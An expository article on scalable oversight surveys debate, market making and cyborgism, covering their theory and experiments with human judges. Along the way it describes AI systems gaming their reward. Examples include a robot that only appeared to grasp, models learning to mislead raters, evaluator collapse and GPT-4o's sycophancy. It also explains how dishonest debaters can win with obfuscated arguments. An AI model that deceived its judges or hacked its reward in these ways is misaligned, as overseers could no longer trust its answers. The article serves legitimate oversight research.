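# Debate, Market Making and Cyborgism as Ways to Combine Human and AI Reasoning in Oversight

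## The problem of answers that people cannot check

Debate, market making and cyborgism are three proposals for dividing reasoning between a person and an AI model. They respond to the problem that, as models improve, people depend more on answers they cannot check. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, gave the example of someone asking a language model to suggest molecules that might treat a new disease. The model may combine more information than any human specialist could, so its list could be better than any a person would draw up. Doctors cannot tell this from the list, because a molecule that will work can look much the same on paper as one that merely resembles published drugs. Bowman considers such a list pretty useless if nobody knows why the model gave it.

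### What training on approval rewards

The same difficulty arises earlier, when developers train the model. They usually start from a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text, and turn it into an assistant partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a reward signal scores them, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the signal comes from people's ratings. Rating every response by hand would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to score responses as the raters would. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the reward.

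*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three easily confused quantities. R* is what the developers really want, such as a correct answer. R^human is the rating that a person with limited time gives. R^train is an automatic imitation of that rating, and the only one of the three that training directly increases. If raters approve polished wrong answers as readily as right ones, R^train is nearly the same for both, and a model can gain reward by making its answers more polished. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. It requires no intention to deceive. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early case in which people compared pairs of video clips of a robot learning to grasp, and the robot learned a movement that only looked like grasping. The researchers had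 to add visual cues so that the raters could judge depth.

For language models, the experimental evidence is weaker than it first appeared. Wen and colleagues trained models on reading-comprehension and programming tasks, then asked people to judge the answers within three to ten minutes. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading experiments had shortened the stories so much that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never received the story. When they repaired one of the three set-ups, which also meant moving to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they used the newer model but left the stories shortened, accuracy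 stayed near chance and the reward hacking still did not return. They did not repeat the part with human raters. The safest reading is that an evaluator without access to the facts cannot teach accuracy, and that whether it teaches deception depends on details that are not yet well understood.

Chandna and colleagues accept the general incentive and point out that it has already caused trouble in a commercial product, although the feedback there came from users rather than paid raters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known case. An April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. The company thinks several changes together had weakened the main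 reward signal. Its trial had looked good because the small number of users in it liked the model.

An AI rater has the same weakness as the human rater it replaces. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was rewarded according to an AI evaluator's answers to questions about the model's work. After enough training, accuracy fell sharply while reward kept rising. The model's reasoning had filled with assertions such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Giving the evaluator the true answer for as little as 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse, but this requires someone who knows those answers.

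Scalable oversight means methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot evaluate without help. Some researchers at Google DeepMind prefer the term "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also suggest just handling many cases.

### Why keep a person involved

One argument for a human role is the economic principle of comparative advantage, which explains how a worker who is worse at every task can still add to joint output. Suppose that reviewing a report takes three source checks and one judgement about whether the report serves its purpose. An AI can do 60 checks or 20 judgements in an hour, and a person can do 6 checks or 5 judgements. Working separately, the AI reviews 10 reports an hour and the person about 1.4. If the person makes only judgements, and the AI does all the checks and the remaining judgements, together they review 12.5. The gain arises because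 the AI gives up three checks for each judgement it makes, while the person gives up only 1.2.

This depends on AI time being scarce. Anyone who can run a second copy of the AI for less than the person's wage gets 20 reports an hour, and comparative advantage then implies only that the person should do some work, though not necessarily this work. The example is also about speed, whereas oversight is mostly about errors.

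People can help an AI if they make different errors from it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI and human raters check 1,918 sentences for factual accuracy. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of the humans 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was low, the humans scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%, so leaving only those sentences to the humans raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This is an absolute advantage on a small part of the work, not a comparative one. It may be hard to exploit elsewhere. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found that groups of raters were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of nearly 4,000 safety-related items, but the methods they tested for combining the two gained little.

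Even as models improve and human skill becomes a weaker reason to involve people, trustworthiness remains a good one. Bowman wants every answer that people rely on to rest ultimately on something a human fully understood. A listener asked him why models should not just defend whichever side they believe, as scientists do in peer review. He replied that nobody should assume a model will pick the side its evidence best supports, and compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect. On this view, a slow and less knowledgeable judge is worth having as long as the models cannot steer the judge's conclusions.

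Some answers also depend on people's purposes. A reader's comment on Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) compares the AI to a lawyer drafting a contract for a business owner. The lawyer knows the law, but only the owner knows what the contract is for, and the commenter doubted that centuries of practice had produced a good way to combine their knowledge. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes a related distinction between theories of oversight. Its own theory treats claims as true or false regardless of what anyone thinks, and the human as a checker who may make mistakes. In the formal analyses of debate that it discusses, human judgements define what counts as correct. The drug question involves both facts and human judgements. Doctors can be wrong about whether a molecule blocks a virus, which is a matter of fact.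 But people must decide which side effects are worth accepting for a cure, however good the AI becomes at chemistry.

### Simulated reasoning

Two of the proposals rely on models that simulate reasoning, in different senses. A base model continues text, and a correct answer is only one of many plausible continuations. Cotra observed that GPT-3, an early large language model, seemed to have learned enough medicine to give better health advice than strangers on the internet, but that it would respond to a health question as a random internet user would.

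*Cyborgism* (Kees and janus, 2023), an essay on using such models in research, calls the base model a simulator. The model produces a probability distribution over what comes next, the software samples from it and adds the result to the text, and the process repeats. Depending on how the text begins, the result may read like the reasoning of a careful chemist or of a crank. On this view, the characters in the text can have aims but the simulator has none.

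A model can also learn the much narrower task of predicting what a particular person would conclude about a question after hearing the relevant arguments, even if the person hasn't heard them yet. The predicted answer can be wrong because the model misjudges the person, or because the model predicts the person's conclusion correctly but that conclusion is mistaken.

### The three proposals

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two AI debaters argue for competing answers in short alternating statements. Each debater makes its own arguments and attacks the other's. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The judge's verdict determines the answer and, during training, the reward, so debate is meant to produce both an answer and a model that argues honestly.

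Hubinger (2020) proposed market making in *AI safety via market making*. One model, the market maker, predicts what the human will finally believe, while another, the trader, generates the arguments that most change that prediction. The trader therefore attacks the current prediction rather than an opponent. The human's belief after reading the arguments determines how accurate the predictions were. Developers then discard the trader and use the market maker alone to give answers that approximate the human's reflective equilibrium, the belief that no further argument would change.

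In cyborgism, a person closely steers a base model, choosing among its continuations at every step and cutting off the bad ones. The result is whatever writing or ideas remain. No model is assigned to criticize, so criticism comes from the person or from critical passages that the person gets the model to write. Kees and janus reserve the word "cyborg" for arrangements in which human preferences alone direct the joint thinking.

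Cyborgism was proposed as a way to speed up alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, without building autonomous AI agents to do the research. Treating it as a method of oversight extends it considerably, because the essay offers no procedure for establishing that a given answer is correct. The essay also describes much of the evidence that the approach works as anecdotal.

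### How researchers test such methods

A test of an oversight method needs questions that the judge cannot answer but the experimenter can. Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The less capable group tries to get reliable work from the model without the experts' help, and the experts assess the result at the end. For instance, non-clinicians might try to get sound medical advice from a model, which clinicians would then assess. The hope is that a method that repeatedly passes this test will also work on questions for which no experts exist.

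Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version that used answer keys in place of the experts. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One task, MMLU, used specialised exam questions. The other, QuALITY, asked about stories of some 5,000 words, which participants could not read in full within the five-minute limit. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

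| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person chatting with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Human experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than either the people or the model alone, which is encouraging for such a simple method. But the participants learned the right answer after each question, which real overseers would not. The researchers also excluded the best of the five participants on each of the two tasks, because that person had outperformed the model without help. The participants' combined vote was also overconfident. When it reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

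Later experiments create the gap between judge and model in several ways. Many use information asymmetry, where the debaters can read a story but the judge sees only the excerpts they quote. As Bowman notes, a long enough debate ends up quoting the whole story, and the judge can then ignore the arguments and read it. Such a test also provides little evidence about reasoning that would be too hard for the judge even with all the evidence. GPQA, a set of questions written by scientists with PhD-level training, comes closer to that case, since scientists from other fields do poorly on it even after searching the web for half an hour or more. Other experimenters use a weaker AI model as the judge, which is cheap but leaves open whether people would react to the arguments the same way.

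The result of any such test depends on what the method is compared with. The direct-answer baseline, which is the judge's accuracy without arguments from the models, shows whether the method helps the judge at all. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions without an opponent. Experimenters commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a win for debate shows that an opponent helps when the adviser may be arguing for a falsehood. Showing that debate also beats asking an ordinary assistant for its best answer requires a further comparison with the model's accuracy on its own. A method can beat both the direct-answer baseline and consultancy and still leave the judge less accurate than the model alone, in which case the argument for using it has to be based on trust rather than accuracy.

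## How debate works and why honesty is supposed to win

### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues set out the basic game in five steps:

1. Two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

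Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which a model plays many rounds against a copy of itself. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at Go this way. The task gets harder at a suitable pace because Alice at first only has to beat a poor debater, and Bob improves as she does. A reward model could judge most rounds in place of people, as in RLHF. After training, the developers can skip the debate and use only the answers, since a model that has learned to face a capable critic should already give answers that would survive one.

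Unlike lawyers in court, the debaters choose what they argue for. If both think the answer is yes, both can say yes, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater can also win by refuting a single point, however many others the opponent has made, whereas speakers in a debating contest lose marks for leaving an opponent's point unanswered.

### Why lying should be harder

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may be true in some settings and false in others. Where it is true, a lying debater faces an opponent who benefits from exposing the lie. They therefore expect honesty at every Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone. They also hope for two things that don't follow from the claim about lying: that ordinary training can reach such an equilibrium,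 and that the resulting models will be about as capable as models trained with no safety measures.

Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't dispute that, she loses. If she does dispute it, the judge can settle the debate by looking up the processing time, without having to compare Alaska and Bali as a whole.

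The judge has heard nothing about beaches, prices or summers in Alaska. Alice can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The debate follows one of an enormous number of possible lines of argument, and the judge can ignore the rest only by assuming that both debaters used their best arguments. On that assumption, Alice would have raised a better objection to Bali than the passport if she had one, so the fact that she didn't is evidence that there isn't one.

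Irving and colleagues compare the judge of a debate to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can see who wins, and one game is some evidence of who is stronger. But if a debater is too weak to find the decisive objection, its failure to object is very weak evidence that the opponent is right. Most of the later theoretical work addresses this difficulty in some form.

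Some questions will be too hard to settle within the limit. Judges should then reward a debater who admits this and can defend the admission. Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. The right balance is hard to strike, because debate would be useless if "nobody can know" always won.

### What a limited judge can decide in theory

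Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough definition of feasible. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes problems that seem to need exponential time, such as working out which player would win a move-limited game of Go if both played perfectly.

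In the analogy, a polynomial-time algorithm takes the place of the human judge. Working alone, it can solve only problems that are feasible in the first place. If Alice may hand it a proposed solution, it can also deal with problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as with a Sudoku. If Bob may then reply, Alice wins only when she has a statement that the judge would accept whatever Bob says next. With H for the judge's verdict on a question q, this condition is

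∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

or "there is an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts". Further turns add further pairs of "there is" and "for every", and each makes harder problems decidable. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game covers the whole of PSPACE. For any problem in that class, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play by the debaters produces the right answer.

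Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Suppose the question is how many primes are below a billion. Alice states the total and the number in the lower half of the range, which fixes her number for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until a single number is left, after about 30 halvings. The judge then tests whether that number is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up.

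This works only if Bob knows which half contains the false count, and for large enough ranges no realistic computer could work that out. The theorem avoids the problem by giving both debaters unlimited computing power and assuming that they play perfectly. It also replaces the human with an algorithm that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues say that these are only analogies and that they don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They take the result to mean that a weak judge need not limit a strong model.

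The second debater matters when the computation depends on human judgement. A 1992 result shows that a single untrusted machine can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem. But *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that such proofs need a precise mathematical description of the whole computation. Nobody has one for human judgement. Researchers can ask a person a question and get an answer, but they can't inspect the process in between, so they model the person as a black box. The single-machine result fails when the computation consults a black box, but the result for debate still holds.

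### The 2018 digit experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from only four or six of its inked pixels, chosen at random. Two debaters, one assigned to be honest and the other to lie, could both see the whole image. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which then classified the digit.

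In the main version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start and keep to it, and the judge chose only between the two claims. The researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted the image as a win for the honest player only if every lie failed. In a harder version, the liar named nothing in advance and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. The table gives the percentage of images on which the judge chose the right digit.

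| Pixels shown | Chosen at random | Debate, lie left open | Debate, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

Making the dishonest debater commit to one claim made a large difference, because an honest debater can't aim its evidence at a claim that keeps changing when challenged. Most of the lies that succeeded were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only inked pixels. The best way to show that a 5 is not an 8 is to point to a gap where an 8 would have a stroke, and the rules did not allow that.

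These figures are only a modest start. The debaters could not misreport a pixel, unlike debaters using words, who can misreport nearly anything. A search program, rather than a trained model, chose each move after trying 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, so the experiment approximated perfect play but did not test whether training would lead to it. The baseline used random pixels, so the gain combines the effect of having an opponent with the effect of letting someone who knows the digit choose half the evidence.

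The researchers also played an informal version in which two people argued over whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. They found lying extremely difficult. In their example, the honest player says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar can't agree, so he calls it a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would continue above or below the spot, and the liar has to explain that too. He needs more lies to support each one, and all of them must fit a picture that his opponent can see. Eventually the players disagree about the colour of one pixel, and the honest player reveals it to the judge.

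### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge, including a series on physics problems. Some dishonest tactics had remedies. For example, a debater might say something ambiguous and later adopt whichever meaning was convenient, which the researchers countered with cross-examination. When a model makes a statement, the developers save a copy of the model, and the opponent can later question that copy, which has no record of the debate since then. A dishonest debater must therefore settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself.

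They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a long argument that both debaters know contains an error, although neither can say where. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number made by multiplying two primes. Fast tests can show that such a number is not prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. Suppose the dishonest debater claims it has no factors, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false but can't tell which. Whichever one she challenges, her opponent can split it into claims about smaller ranges, and almost every range the judge might check will contain no factor.

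A dishonest debater can claim that a long, correct argument contains a mistake, just as an honest debater can about a flawed one. In both cases, one debater calls the argument sound, the other insists that it contains an error but can't find it, and the steps that the judge checks turn out to be fine. The judge would reject many correct arguments by always siding with the accuser and accept false ones by always siding with the arguer.

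Barnes and Christiano did not think the RSA case would fool anyone in practice, since a judge could learn that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. The physics debates worried them more. They believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, and they saw no reliable way to tell these from honest arguments. An arguer can build one without knowing which claims are false. The arguer keeps supporting the answer with plausible subclaims that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. If the answer is wrong, some of the subclaims will be false.

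This undermined the hope people drew from the PSPACE result. Debaters with unlimited computing power could always find the error, but real debaters can't. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if checking random steps would probably expose a flaw. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough to fail only when many steps are wrong. If an argument has 1,000 steps and a single fatal error, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

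Expertise poses a related difficulty, because a specialist may be rightly 90% confident of something from long experience without being able to write down steps that a layperson could check. If a model knows things in the same way, an honest debater may have only a long argument to offer, one in which it cannot vouch for every detail.

### Doubly-efficient debate

One way to prevent such arguments is to make Alice write everything out, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). In the basic protocol, Alice records every step as she carries out the task. Bob reads the record and either accepts it or names one step as wrong. The judge looks only at that step and whatever it directly depends on. If the step is wrong, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice does. Since a person could assess every step, Bob can find an error by going through the record,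 and Alice has no unsolved subproblem in which to hide one.

The name refers to limits on the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If solving the problem directly takes T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T log T, only a little more. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power, so within this model it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The researchers give the example of a model that drafts a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. People could provide a training signal for the whole contract while reading only a fixed number of its sentences.

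One version of the protocol allows for inconsistency in human judgement. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and is told to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. When she excludes a study, she must also estimate how likely a person would be to agree that it is flawed, say 75%. If Bob challenges her, human raters judge whether the study is flawed, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. Each debate then favours the correct side with a probability of at least 60%, and taking the majority verdict over repeated debates makes the result more reliable.

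This version also requires that small changes in how people judge individual steps cannot add up to a large change in the final answer. If no single judgement's probability shifts by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of K. If K is constant, so is that number, but it can still be large. With the figures in the published protocol, K = 1 means about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one challenge. The theorem is therefore much more informative about how the number of judgements grows with the length of the task than about how many would be needed in practice.

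The guarantee also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements are right, at least on average. A later section covers people's systematic errors. The most limiting requirement is that Alice must be able to write out a complete argument for the answer, one that people could verify in full if they had enough time. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting why every part works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism beforehand. The original game was meant to avoid this work by letting the debaters expand only the part in dispute.

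### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tried to recover that advantage by having Bob estimate probabilities instead of finding the error. Alice, the prover, says whether a claim is true and breaks it into subclaims that would settle it. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. At the last level, a human judgement determines the correct answer. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses in the same proportion if she did not.

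Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which one. In the original game, Bob would have to guess which subclaim was false, and would usually guess wrong. Now he can say that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. If Alice bets that one of them is true, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. An error that nobody can find no longer helps her, because she now has to find something wrong with Bob's probabilities.

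Code review works in a similar way. Reviewers often miss a bug when reading code, but they can usually tell which parts of a program are likely to have one, and they can ask for tests. Alice would have to supply enough tests to make it likely that the program works, though no single test proves it. If the code fails in a way neither can identify, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she won't be able to show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

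Bob could still try to cheat an honest Alice by giving absurd probabilities. To deter this, the protocol also compares his estimates across rounds. If he says that a claim is probably false and then rates all the subclaims that would establish it as probably true, Alice can collect a reward for the inconsistency. If he stays consistent by lying in every round, the human judge catches him at the end. The rewards increase each round, so Alice gains more by catching Bob late than she lost earlier.

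The proof gives two guarantees. First, if Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a suitable way of breaking down the problem, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does, where d is the number of levels and ρ measures how sensitive her argument is to errors. Second, for any strategy Alice might use, a Bob with only moderately more computing power can limit her average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly, but the second guarantee is an average over many questions and does not ensure the right verdict in any particular debate.

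A suitable breakdown satisfies the stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ times ε. Take the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ = 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all be correct is far more fragile. If one randomly chosen step is wrong each time, each step has only a 1% chance of error but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ = 100.

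The theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong. It defined stability in terms of how likely each subclaim is given the others. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead. The corrected version appeared in July 2026.

Stability is needed only for the protocol to be useful. If Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it even if it is true, so the protocol rejects some correct answers but does not reward false ones. Mathematical proofs are the obvious example, since one bad step ruins a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having models write the mathematical parts of an argument in a form that a computer can verify, such as the proof language Lean, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

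The proof is hard to apply directly for two reasons. First, the computing power Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round. Ten subclaims increase it by a factor of about a billion, so each round can have only a few. Second, to show that a good enough Bob exists, the proof uses a procedure that would require the true answers, so training would have to find him another way.

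### Ruling out fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), by several of the same researchers, presents a simpler protocol. Alice again breaks up her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with odds that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there. The judge rules on the last subclaim reached.

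Their example is an AI that has written a social science paper and says that most of the literature supports one of its assumptions. If Alice claims that two thirds of the published papers support the assumption when most do not, at least a quarter of the papers she cites must fail to support it. Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding one of these by picking at random. But if she claims 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one could reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can object to such a narrow margin and win. The researchers think this is reasonable because an argument that combines many rough human judgements should not depend on every one of them being right.

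Debate can require far fewer human judgements than checking every claim. Suppose the argument has three levels, each claim rests on 99 others, and Alice claims a two-thirds majority every time. The bottom level then has about 970,000 claims. If her answer is false, each debate has at least a 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 64, chance of exposing her. After 300 debates, each ending in one human judgement, her chance of escaping exposure is below 1%. An honest Alice loses none of the debates if the judgements are correct.

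This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question rather than on average, and Bob can follow the same rule against any opponent, whereas his best strategy in the earlier protocol depends on how Alice argues. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. They also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better on such problems. Fragile arguments therefore limit this whole line of theory, and overcoming that limit would require some usable knowledge of how people judge.

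If an argument is robust enough for random checks to work, an opponent may not be necessary. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which has a reason to be truthful, and they designed protocols with a single model. These apply when changing a small fraction of the human judgements behind an answer would not change the answer. If that fraction is 1%, the judge needs to check on the order of 100 judgements, however many the full computation uses. But these protocols need the entire computation laid out in advance, whereas debate lets the models decide how to break down a problem as they go, which is closer to how a person would handle an open-ended question.

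### How much the person has to inspect

Human time is limited, and the early theory gave little indication of how much of it a debate would use. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure called debate query complexity, which is the smallest number of bits the judge must look at, across the debate and the original input, to be sure of reaching the right verdict.

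The judge needs to read very few bits. Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in the computation, and Bob points to one that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location Bob gives, the result at that step, and the two values it came from. For a computation of s steps, this takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 43 for a trillion steps, and nearly all of them give the location. The researchers estimated that the judge would read around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. They showed that for essentially every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, no method of debate can do much better.

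However, bits do not measure human effort. Twenty bits might identify one sentence in a long document, but understanding it could take an hour. The result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, as in 2018, so obfuscated arguments do not arise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list two open questions: whether the number of bits stays this low for realistic debaters, and whether debates between actual language models behave the same way.

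All these versions of debate divide the work in a similar way. The models build the argument and search it for flaws, and the person checks the last small step. The person doesn't read most of the debate, and a correct verdict guarantees nothing about the rest of it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can be honest about the question and still use the transcript to disclose information they shouldn't.

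The human judge has only a small part, but must confirm that the subclaims, if true, would establish the claim. Otherwise Alice could support a falsehood with irrelevant truths. The judge must also let one step decide the whole debate, which people may find unnatural. Irving and colleagues worried about cases where a debater makes one moving point and one weaker point, and the opponent then shows that the weaker one was misleading. Under the rules that debater should lose, but the judge may be tempted to keep believing the moving point.

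## Experiments on debate with human judges

The protocols in the previous section leave the judge one small step to check, but most experiments with people have used a looser format. The experimenter takes a question with one right and one wrong answer and assigns one to each debater. The debaters argue in ordinary prose, without having to break their arguments into subclaims, and the judge picks an answer. Unlike in the original proposal, the debaters can't both argue for the answer they believe. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the limits of this free-form debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. With only two answers, a judge who guesses is right half the time, so a score of 60% is only a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

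### Early experiments with stories

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid freelance writers to read a long story from QuALITY and write a short argument for either the right answer to a question or a tempting wrong one, with up to three quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to answer, with access to the full story, the arguments and the quotations. The quotations made people more accurate, but adding the arguments made no clear difference. The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so the researchers suspected that judges needed rebuttals.

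In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), much the same group added rebuttals, kept only the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them five minutes. When judges saw only the story and the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5%, and otherwise abstained. When they also saw the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a demanding comparison because judges without the arguments still had the story and the passages each side thought most useful.

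In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge, who saw only what the debaters quoted. The debaters were people with competitive debating experience. The judge could question them, decided when to stop, and then gave a probability for each answer. Judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the errors in consultancy arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

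Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the story but used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. The extra skill helped the honest side more, which counts against the worry that better debaters will simply be better at deceiving people.

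### Contested claims about COVID-19

People rarely have strong opinions about these stories, as many do about COVID-19. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) therefore used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim of this kind is that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. From 650 people, the researchers selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones.

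Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for and against a claim over three rounds, citing sources the researchers had given them. The judge could question either one. In consultancy, a single copy argued for a side the researchers had picked at random. Judges answered before and after each session, and there were 448 sessions of each kind.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 71.1% for debate and about 56% for consultancy. Among sceptics it was 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the sceptics began almost as accurate as the others. Broad views about the pandemic were apparently only weakly related to how well someone judged a particular claim, so the experiment provides less evidence about correcting false beliefs than the labels suggest.

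The consultancy average combines two very different situations, since the consultant sometimes argued for the truth and sometimes did not. The researchers also reported results for each situation, and combining their figures gives the following percentages of correct answers.

| Session | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63 | 70 |
| Consultant arguing for the truth | 62 | 84 |
| Consultant arguing for a falsehood | 61 | 37 |

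People who heard a truthful consultant were more accurate than people who judged a debate, but those who heard an untruthful one did far worse than if they had heard nothing. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge abandoned it about half the time. Debate therefore gave judges some protection against untruthful advice. On these figures, an adviser that told the truth in more than about 70% of cases would lead to more accurate judgments than debate, as long as people responded to it in the same way. The comparison between debate and consultancy thus depends heavily on how often the experimenters make the consultant argue for a falsehood.

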